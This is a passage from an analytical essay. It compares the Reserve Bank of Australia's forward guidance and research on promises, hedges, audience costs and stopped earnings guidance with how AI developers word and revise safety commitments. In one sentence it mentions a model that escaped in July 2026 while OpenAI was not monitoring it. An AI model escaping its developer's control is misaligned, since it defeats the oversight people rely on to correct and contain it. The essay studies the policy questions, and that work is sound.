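The Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main rate, the cash rate, to 0.25 percent in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and to 0.1 percent that November. Each time, its board said it would not raise the rate until certain economic conditions held. The wording of the conditions and of the expected timing changed as follows.

| Date | Condition for a rise | Expected timing |
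|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Progress towards full employment, and confidence that inflation will be sustainably between 2 and 3 percent | "Some years, but not forever", in a speech by the governor |
| November 2020 | Actual inflation sustainably between 2 and 3 percent | Not for at least three years |
| February 2021 | The same | Not "until 2024 at the earliest" |
| July 2021 | The same | Not before 2024 in the bank's "central scenario" |
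| December 2021 | The same | "Likely to take some time" |
| May 2022 | The board judges that the condition holds | The rate rises to 0.35 percent |

From November 2020, each of these statements combined a promise with a forecast. The board said it "will not" raise the rate until inflation is on target, and that it "does not expect" this to happen until a stated time. The year 2024 was only ever part of the forecast, and the board had dropped that date from its monthly statements by December 2021, five months before it first raised the rate.

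The bank judged that it had kept its promise but that its forecast had been wrong by at least twenty months. Many Australians thought it had broken the promise.

The condition also no longer fitted the economy. The board had written it for an economy in which inflation was too low and would climb slowly into the range, but by May 2022 inflation was above 3 percent and so not "within" the range at all. The board had to interpret the words sensibly. Nobody seems to have objected to that, but it shows how a condition can fail to describe the event it was meant for. An AI company could face the same difficulty if it writes a threshold for one route to a dangerous ability and a model reaches that ability by another.

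#### Why the date drowned out the condition

A year is easier to remember than a statement about sustainable inflation, and the bank repeated the year month after month. The Reserve Bank of Australia cites research suggesting that when a central bank gives both a date and conditions, the media and markets are likely to focus on the date.

The bank had also backed its guidance by buying bonds. From March 2020, it had a target for the return on three-year government bonds, and bought bonds when necessary to hold the return down. In 2021 the target was 0.1 percent and applied to a bond maturing in April 2024. This would have been hard to maintain if investors expected the cash rate to rise much sooner, so bringing forward or removing the date in the guidance would have undermined the bank's own bond policy.

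The board considered describing the uncertainty more fully but decided against it, partly because it feared that the extra detail would make the policy less effective and "muddy" the message that support would continue. The bank benefited from people's confidence about 2024, so it had a reason not to disturb it.

Its officials corrected the misunderstanding when it came up. In February 2021, a journalist asked the governor, Philip Lowe, about a "pledge" of three to four years, and he replied, "I haven’t pledged anything". His deputy said in a lecture that May that policy depended on the economy, not the calendar. But far more people would have heard the date in the monthly statements than a correction in a lecture. Anthropic later accepted responsibility for a similar impression, that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

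Other central banks made forecasts that were just as wrong but handled them differently. In October 2020 the Bank of Canada said its condition would not be met until 2023, and in April 2021 it moved that date to the second half of 2022. New Zealand's central bank made a promise in March 2020 that depended only on time, but limited it to one year and then switched to conditions. Neither approach requires better forecasting, because Canada updated its forecast as the economy changed and New Zealand chose a period short enough that it could keep its promise.

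#### Who paid for the mistake

Most Australian mortgages have variable rates, so households quickly notice changes in the cash rate. The bank raised it by a quarter of a percentage point in May 2022 and by half a point in June. On a variable-rate loan of A$500,000, those two rises would add about A$3,750 a year in interest if the lender passed them on in full. A borrower who had taken the 2024 date as a promise might have borrowed more.

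In Britain, unemployment fell faster than the Bank had forecast, but interest rates stayed where they were, so nobody who had relied on low rates lost out. The Australian episode caused much more anger, probably partly because of this difference and partly because the Australian bank had repeatedly named a specific year.

### What the Reserve Bank concluded and changed

The bank's review, published in November 2022, found that the guidance had worked at first, as part of a larger package. On the day of the March 2020 announcement, the yield on three-year government bonds fell by 0.24 percentage points to 0.34 percent. However, according to the review, nobody can separate the effect of the guidance from that of the bond target and cheap loans to banks.

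The review also found "considerable reputational damage", because so many people had understood the Reserve Bank to be promising that rates would not rise until 2024. A former Reserve Bank economist called the review a "mea culpa", according to The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022).

The bank's main regret in the review was that it had not given a shorter or vaguer period for its forecast. It had also prepared people only for bad news. "At least three years" covers a slow recovery and a very slow one, and the bank did not say publicly what it would do if the recovery was fast. The board had wanted to insure against disaster, which was understandable in 2020, but readers could not learn from its statements that an early rise was possible.

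The bank also thought it had explained too much. To clarify what "sustainably" meant, Lowe said in March 2021 that wages would probably need to grow by more than 3 percent a year. Commentators began to treat this as a wage target, and some later accused the bank of raising rates too late because it was waiting for the wage figures. The review concluded that a condition should normally refer to what the bank is trying to achieve, such as inflation, and leave out its causes. This complicates the usual advice to be specific, because people can come to treat a number offered as an illustration as a commitment if it is the only number they have.

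Under the new approach, the bank normally gives short-term, descriptive guidance, and it may give none at all. It still publishes economic forecasts and explains how it makes decisions, but leaves others to work out when rates will change. Reuters' *Australia's central bank to limit forward guidance on interest rates* (2022) fairly presented this as a retreat after criticism, though the bank kept the option of stronger guidance for when rates are close to zero. Before giving such guidance, it would work through a range of scenarios. It would prefer a simple condition and treat dates with caution.

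In the review's one encouraging example, the bank committed to buying government bonds in fairly short phases and said before each decision what would influence it. It ended the purchases in February 2022 with little trouble. An AI company could similarly make a firm commitment for one generation of models and, before that period ends, publish what will determine the next commitment. Outsiders would know when to expect a change, and the company would not have to predict its needs years ahead.

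An independent review also assessed the bank. CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022) says that attacks on the bank's credibility had added weight to calls for an independent inquiry. The government had announced one in July 2022, and the resulting RBA Review (2023) describes itself as the first independent and comprehensive review since Australia's current approach to monetary policy began in the 1990s. Guidance was only part of the reason for the review, as recent economic events had strained the whole system.

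### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

The Bank of England's promise depended on the unemployment rate, which Britain's national statistics office measures and publishes every month, so the Bank could not delay an awkward figure or choose a more favourable survey. An AI developer, by contrast, usually runs and interprets its own tests. The Australian case is somewhat closer to the developer's, because the board decided for itself whether inflation was "sustainably" in the range, but the inflation figures it was interpreting were public. A developer could hand its tests to an outside body, but no measure of dangerous capability is as well understood as the unemployment rate.

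Central banks also have no rivals in setting their country's interest rate, so neither the British nor the Australian bank had to consider whether a less careful competitor would take its place if it waited. The Bank of England's knockouts concerned inflation and financial stability, which are its own responsibilities. Neither bank's promise has a counterpart to the clauses about rivals found in AI safety frameworks, or to Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing its pause commitment.

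Neither bank stood to make money by going back on its guidance. Their difficulties came from bad forecasts, whereas an AI company may be tempted to release a profitable model even when its forecast was right. The two cases are therefore better evidence about how people interpret conditional statements than about whether a company will keep an expensive promise.

A central bank can correct many of its mistakes at the next meeting. Some critics say the Reserve Bank of Australia was late to raise interest rates, but it then raised them quickly. An AI developer cannot recover model weights that someone has already copied, even if it withdraws the model from sale, so it has less room than a central bank to wait for better evidence once it reaches a threshold.

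## How observers respond to promises, hedges, silence and reversals

Many Australians thought their central bank had broken a promise, but nobody can tell how much of their anger came from the bank's wording and how much from their larger mortgage payments. Experiments can separate such causes because researchers decide who hears which statement and what happens next. Psychologists and political scientists have run such experiments on promises, admissions of uncertainty, and threats that leaders fail to carry out. The best evidence about silence comes from the stock market, where the causes are harder to separate because companies choose what to stop publishing.

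These studies are about puzzles, unemployment figures, wars and company profits. Applying them to an AI developer takes some care, particularly because its most attentive readers are specialists who compare each version of a framework with the previous one.

### Broken, kept and exceeded promises

Gneezy and Epley (2014), in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding*, asked whether people reward exceeding a promise as strongly as they punish breaking one. Chicago Booth's *Don’t bother doing more than you promised* describes one of their experiments. Sixty undergraduates could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40, but didn't have time to solve them all alone. The researchers paired each student with a volunteer who promised to solve 10. They had secretly told some volunteers to solve 10 and others to solve 5 or 15.

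Gneezy and Epley predicted that breaking a promise would hurt someone's standing but that exceeding it would not improve it, and their experiments supported this. In one experiment, five puzzles more than promised gained a student as much money as a shortfall of five lost. If only the money mattered, students should have been about as pleased by the extra work as they were annoyed by the shortfall.

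Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts how happy participants said they were on a scale from −5 to 5. At the time, a broken promise scored about −3, a kept one 4 and an exceeded one 3. When people thought back on the promises later, the scores were about −2, 3 and 3.5. Kept promises scored about five to seven points higher than broken ones. Exceeded promises scored about one point lower than kept ones at the time and half a point higher later.

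People's reactions to promises seem to come from the promise itself, not simply from disliking losses more than they enjoy gains. *Time* reports another of Gneezy's findings, that people are happier when someone surpasses their expectations than when someone merely meets them. According to the abstract in CME Outfitters' *Keep your promises but don't exceed them*, a final experiment suggested that people overvalue kept promises rather than undervalue exceeded ones.

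The evidence that exceeding a promise brings no extra credit is much weaker than the evidence that breaking one counts against the promiser. If the 60 students were split evenly, each group had only 20 people. An experiment of that size reliably detects only very large differences, of around 0.9 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra effort. Gneezy and Epley found similar results with hypothetical and remembered promises, but these are further from real behaviour. A critic at Big Think, annoyed by the publisher's promotion of the paper, wrote that it "in reality found very little", which seems fair about exceeded promises but too harsh about broken ones.

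If the results apply to AI companies, a company gets more credit for beating a public goal than for exceeding a firm promise. For example, Anthropic met its jailbreak goal almost three months early, and observers might have given it less credit if it had promised the result outright. A company could promise only the precautions it can guarantee and publish the others it plans as goals.

However, the volunteers' promises came due within one session, and the volunteers either kept or broke them. None announced halfway through that they had reconsidered. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before the commitment required a pause, and the experiment therefore can't show whether people treat that as a broken promise.

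### Uncertainty in words and in numbers

Organisations often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with 5,780 people across five British experiments. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower".

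The researchers combined the four online experiments to estimate average effects. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, relative to people who saw no uncertainty.

| What participants judged | Effect of a numerical range | Effect of a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

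An effect of −0.21 means that about 58 percent of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the source more than the average person who read the verbal statement did. For the numerical range, the figure is 51 percent, which is almost no effect.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence on promises. The researchers registered their plan for the fourth experiment in advance and recruited a sample that matched the British population by age, gender and region. The experiment was about migration, a divisive topic. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

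The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. All the participants had volunteered, so they may not represent the BBC's whole audience.

The verbal statement also contained less information. Readers can see from a range how wrong the number might be, but with "somewhat higher or lower" they have to guess, so it's reasonable for them to trust the number less. van der Bles and colleagues suggest that precision may also stop an admission of uncertainty from looking like incompetence. But openness did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments. A company that publishes honest ranges can expect to lose little trust, and probably won't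 gain much.

Readers missed the mildest hedges. Adding "an estimated" to 116,000 or "around" to 101,000 did not make people think the figures were less certain. Readers may also miss "aim to" in a safety framework, much as some journalists reported the Bank of England's stated intention as a pledge.

The experiments covered facts about the past and present, and the researchers acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle. The experiments also didn't test hedged promises. "Between 88 and 95 percent of attacks failed" expresses uncertainty about a fact, while "we may delay release" leaves open what the company will choose to do. The results are therefore useful for writing a risk report, but they offer little help in choosing between "we will" and "we may".

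### What people punish when a leader backs down

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the domestic penalty leaders face when they make a foreign threat and then back down. In theory, voters' anger makes threats credible, because a leader who expects to be punished for backing down will avoid bluffing. The penalty is hard to measure from historical cases, since leaders who expect a severe one will rarely make empty threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by embedding experiments in public opinion surveys, and provided the first direct evidence of the penalty. It appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew as the leader escalated further before backing down.

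Later researchers disagree somewhat about how settled the finding is. Bearce and Cook (2015) write that experiments on the psychology behind audience costs have had "somewhat mixed results". Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) write in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that people of all parties consistently disapprove of leaders who jeopardise their country's reputation for resolve. Both could be right if people reliably punish leaders who back down but researchers still disagree about why.

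Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked whether audiences care more about consistency between words and deeds or about the policy itself. Someone who values consistency would object to Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause commitment even if the new policy were better, while someone who cares about policy would consider only whether the change made a catastrophe less likely. Critics of the withdrawal included both kinds of people, which is partly why they were arguing about different questions.

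A pause commitment also differs from a military threat because it is a promise not to do something. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argue that if the public punishes inconsistency itself, it should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. They tested this in a survey experiment. Their case is a much closer parallel than a military threat to a developer that releases a model after promising not to.

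Even a large penalty may be too small to change what a leader does. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the political damage from going to war. Suppose a president would lose 15 points of approval by backing down and 25 by going to war. The president would still prefer to back down, so the threat would not be very credible. Trager's two large survey experiments measure approval after every outcome, including war.

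A similar comparison for AI would need to include what happens to a company that keeps its promise. If a developer paused for six months and lost its best customers and half its researchers, avoiding criticism would seem a small benefit. Researchers who survey people about broken promises rarely ask how they would treat a company that kept its promise despite heavy losses.

A leader who backs down can also say that circumstances have changed. Levendusky and Horowitz studied in 2012 whether new information excuses the reversal, and Bearce and Cook include their experiment among the mixed results. AI companies nearly always give this excuse when they revise a framework, and it is often true. But outsiders have trouble judging it, because the company usually has the information first and may be the only one that can check it. Evidence from financial markets shows how much difference it makes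 when everyone can see the reason.

### Companies that stop forecasting their earnings

Many listed companies publish a forecast of the next quarter's profits, known as earnings guidance. The law doesn't require it, so a company can stop at any time, and investors must then decide how to interpret its silence. In the models of Grossman and Milgrom, investors should assume the worst.

In the working paper *Is Silence Golden?*, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006) searched press releases and transcripts from October 2000 to January 2006 and found 96 companies that publicly gave up quarterly guidance. Of these, 72 stopped giving guidance altogether and 24 switched to annual forecasts. After adjusting for surprises in the latest earnings, they estimated that share prices fell by an average of 4.8 percent over the three days around the announcement. The published version, *Is silence golden?* (2011),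 also covers companies that stopped without announcing it, and again reports a negative return around the announcements.

Companies that stopped issuing earnings guidance often said they wanted investors to focus on the long term, but their shares had recently performed worse than those of companies that continued. Similarly, NYU Stern reports that companies that stopped had met or beaten analysts' forecasts 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for those that continued.

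#### Why the fall doesn't measure silence

The 4.8 percent reflects investors' reaction to several pieces of news, not just the decision to go quiet. Of the 73 companies in that part of the analysis, 54 announced the decision alongside their quarterly earnings. Some also lowered their forecasts for the coming months. Adjusting for the earnings surprise removes the effect of only one of these pieces of news.

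The companies that made a separate announcement had similar losses, which suggests that the earnings news was not the whole explanation. But there were only 19 of them, and they had still chosen when to stop giving guidance. A company whose sales are falling may stop because it expects a bad year, and its share price might have fallen within weeks anyway as the bad news emerged in other ways.

Chen and colleagues found some support for this. Share prices fell further at companies where analysts then made larger cuts to their forecasts, so investors seem to have treated the decision to stop as a warning about profits, which is how the theory says people should interpret silence. But the analysts may have learned of the trouble from something else the company published that day. The companies chose whether to stop, rather than being assigned at random, so the data can't separate these explanations.

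The companies in this study also announced that they were stopping, so they weren't fully silent. When an AI company leaves a test out of its next safety report, there is no announcement and no obvious date from which to measure how outsiders react.

Companies that said they were stopping to focus investors on the long term lost less than others, after adjusting for their size and past performance. Investors may have believed the explanation, or companies with better prospects may have been more likely to give it.

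#### When everyone has the same excuse

The start of the pandemic was a fairer test of how investors respond to silence. By late June 2020, more than 40 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 had withdrawn their guidance, and earlier research found that investors hadn't punished them for it. Investors could see that nobody could forecast profits in a lockdown, so silence revealed little about any particular company.

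Call, Melessa and Volant (2024), in *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*, followed 180 companies that had regularly given guidance and suspended it in spring 2020. By the end of 2021, 110 had resumed and 70 had not, which was more than three times the usual rate of stopping. The 70 had benefited less from guidance before the pandemic, for example because they had missed analysts' forecasts more often.

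Their shares then outperformed over the next 6 and 12 months, whereas companies that stopped between 2010 and 2019 had underperformed. Call and colleagues conclude that many of the 70 companies had wanted to stop for years but were afraid of looking weak. They argue that voluntary disclosure creates an implicit commitment, because a company that publishes something once shows that it can do so again. This is good evidence but not proof, because the pandemic was an unusual time for share prices and the companies still chose whether to resume.

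AI developers have created similar expectations. Once a company has published biology test results for three models, readers will wonder why a fourth has none. But if several developers drop the same test after a security scare, each can cite the others' decisions, and readers will learn much less from any one omission. The pandemic results also suggest that some developers would never bring the test back.

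#### Do investors notice what is missing?

Investors don't seem to be as suspicious of silence as the theory requires. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* confirms that companies that give no earnings guidance go on to report worse earnings than companies that do. It argues that share prices don't fully reflect this bad news until the earnings come out. Professional investors have money at stake and expect a forecast on a fixed date each quarter. If they underreact to silence, a member of the public is unlikely to notice that a 200-page safety report lacks a section.

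Investors also turn to other sources. Palmon, Peng and Yezegel, in *Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts’ research*, found that after a company stopped giving guidance, its share price reacted more strongly to changes in outside analysts' recommendations, with a greater effect for companies that were harder to understand. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes less would give more influence to outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. That helps only if the evaluators can see information the company no longer publishes. Chen and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate after guidance stopped, even though companies put more information in their press releases.

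### Competence, honesty and follow-through

Trust in an AI company can mean at least three things: trust in its competence to build a safeguard that works, in its honesty about test results, or in its willingness to keep a promise when doing so becomes expensive. A company can have one of these qualities without the others. When OpenAI's chief scientist said that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped in July 2026, readers had reason to trust the company's honesty more and its competence less.

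Older research by Johnson and Slovic, which van der Bles and colleagues discuss, found the same split. Some participants thought an agency that admitted uncertainty was more honest, but this didn't make up for their doubts about its competence. Others took the uncertainty as a sign of dishonesty.

People don't always judge competence and trustworthiness separately. In the BBC experiment, readers rated statisticians on each, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.80. Both averaged more than 5 out of 7. Perhaps the readers had a general opinion of official statisticians and used it to answer both questions. People with a strong view of an AI company may do the same, so even a survey with separate questions could end up measuring whether they like the company.

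A broken promise seems to damage trust in a company's motives rather than its competence. Time reports that people see those who break promises as more selfish, less generous and less fair, and a company can't answer those judgements with evidence of technical skill. When Anthropic reported how many security issues it had fixed, it gave readers a reason to trust its competence, or at least its effort, but this couldn't reassure someone whose complaint was that the company had withdrawn a commitment. A list of occasions when it had given up revenue for safety would be more relevant.

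A poll that asks only "Do you trust AI companies to keep their safety pledges?" is hard to interpret because people can answer no for different reasons. One person might think the companies are lying, while another might think nobody can build the promised safeguards. Independent audits might reassure the first person but would do little for the second.

### Better-calibrated trust

All the experiments above measure whether trust goes up or down, but more trust is good only if the company deserves it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches how the company behaves.

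A hypothetical company makes ten promises and keeps six. It keeps all five that an outside team can check, but only one of the other five. Three readers estimate the chance that it will keep each promise. A useful score for each reader is the average squared gap between their estimates and the outcomes, where a kept promise counts as 1, a broken one counts as 0, and lower scores are better.

| Reader | Estimates | Average trust | Score |
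|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% for every promise | 90% | 0.33 |
| Knows the overall record | 60% for every promise | 60% | 0.24 |
| Looks for outside checks | 90% with a check, 20% without | 55% | 0.085 |

The third reader trusts the company least on average but predicts its behaviour far better than the other two. A clearer document could lower readers' trust and improve their predictions if it showed them which promises nobody can check. A publicity campaign could raise trust but make predictions worse.

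In their second experiment on uncertainty, van der Bles and colleagues varied the width of the range around an unemployment figure, making the widest four times the narrowest. Readers noticed the range, but its width didn't clearly change how uncertain they thought the figure was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A company that publishes a risk estimate of 1 to 4 percent should therefore explain whether that range is wide for such an estimate and how it compares with the previous model's.

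The researchers also argue, sensibly, that people who had assumed a figure was exact are right to trust it less when they learn it isn't. By the same reasoning, readers of Anthropic's escape clause should perhaps never have had some of the trust that the company lost in February 2026. If a survey found that a revision had reduced trust, we still wouldn't know whether readers had become better or worse at predicting the company.

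### Readers who compare one version with the next

The findings on earnings guidance probably apply best to experts. Financial analysts follow the same companies for years, know what each one normally publishes and notice when it stops. Specialists who follow AI frameworks do much the same, so they are likely to treat a missing test as a warning, and to be more forgiving if the reason is public and affects every developer. However, analysts learn within three months whether their suspicions about profits were correct, while someone who suspects that a developer wouldn't honour its halt rule may wait years to find out, and so has fewer chances to learn how much suspicion is appropriate.

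The finding that readers overlook mild hedges probably doesn't apply to specialists, who look for words such as "may" and "where appropriate". SaferAI deducts marks for them in its ratings. Professional forecasters also seem to have understood the Bank of England's condition better than some newspapers did.

It's less clear whether experts share the public's preference for numbers over words. They may think better of a company that gives a precise range, or they may know enough about the tests to distrust the precision, as with xAI's exact but lenient limit on dishonesty.

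Gneezy and Epley's results are the hardest to apply. The students they studied had personally received a promise and would lose money if the volunteer broke it. Most experts on AI policy have received no such promise, though someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment is closer to the students' position. Experts also see a long series of decisions by the same company, so they may treat a broken promise less as an insult and more as evidence about whether the company will keep the next one. The surveys on military threats have a similar limit, since voters judging an imagined president don't have several earlier versions of the threat to compare.

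None of these experiments gave people two versions of the same policy and asked what the change meant. Researchers could do this fairly easily with the public frameworks by showing specialists an old and a new text, and varying whether the company flags the weakened commitment, gives a reason or provides ninety days' notice. They could then ask separately about the company's competence, honesty and follow-through, and have each specialist estimate the probability that the company would delay a model under stated conditions. Several years later, they could compare those estimates with what the company did.
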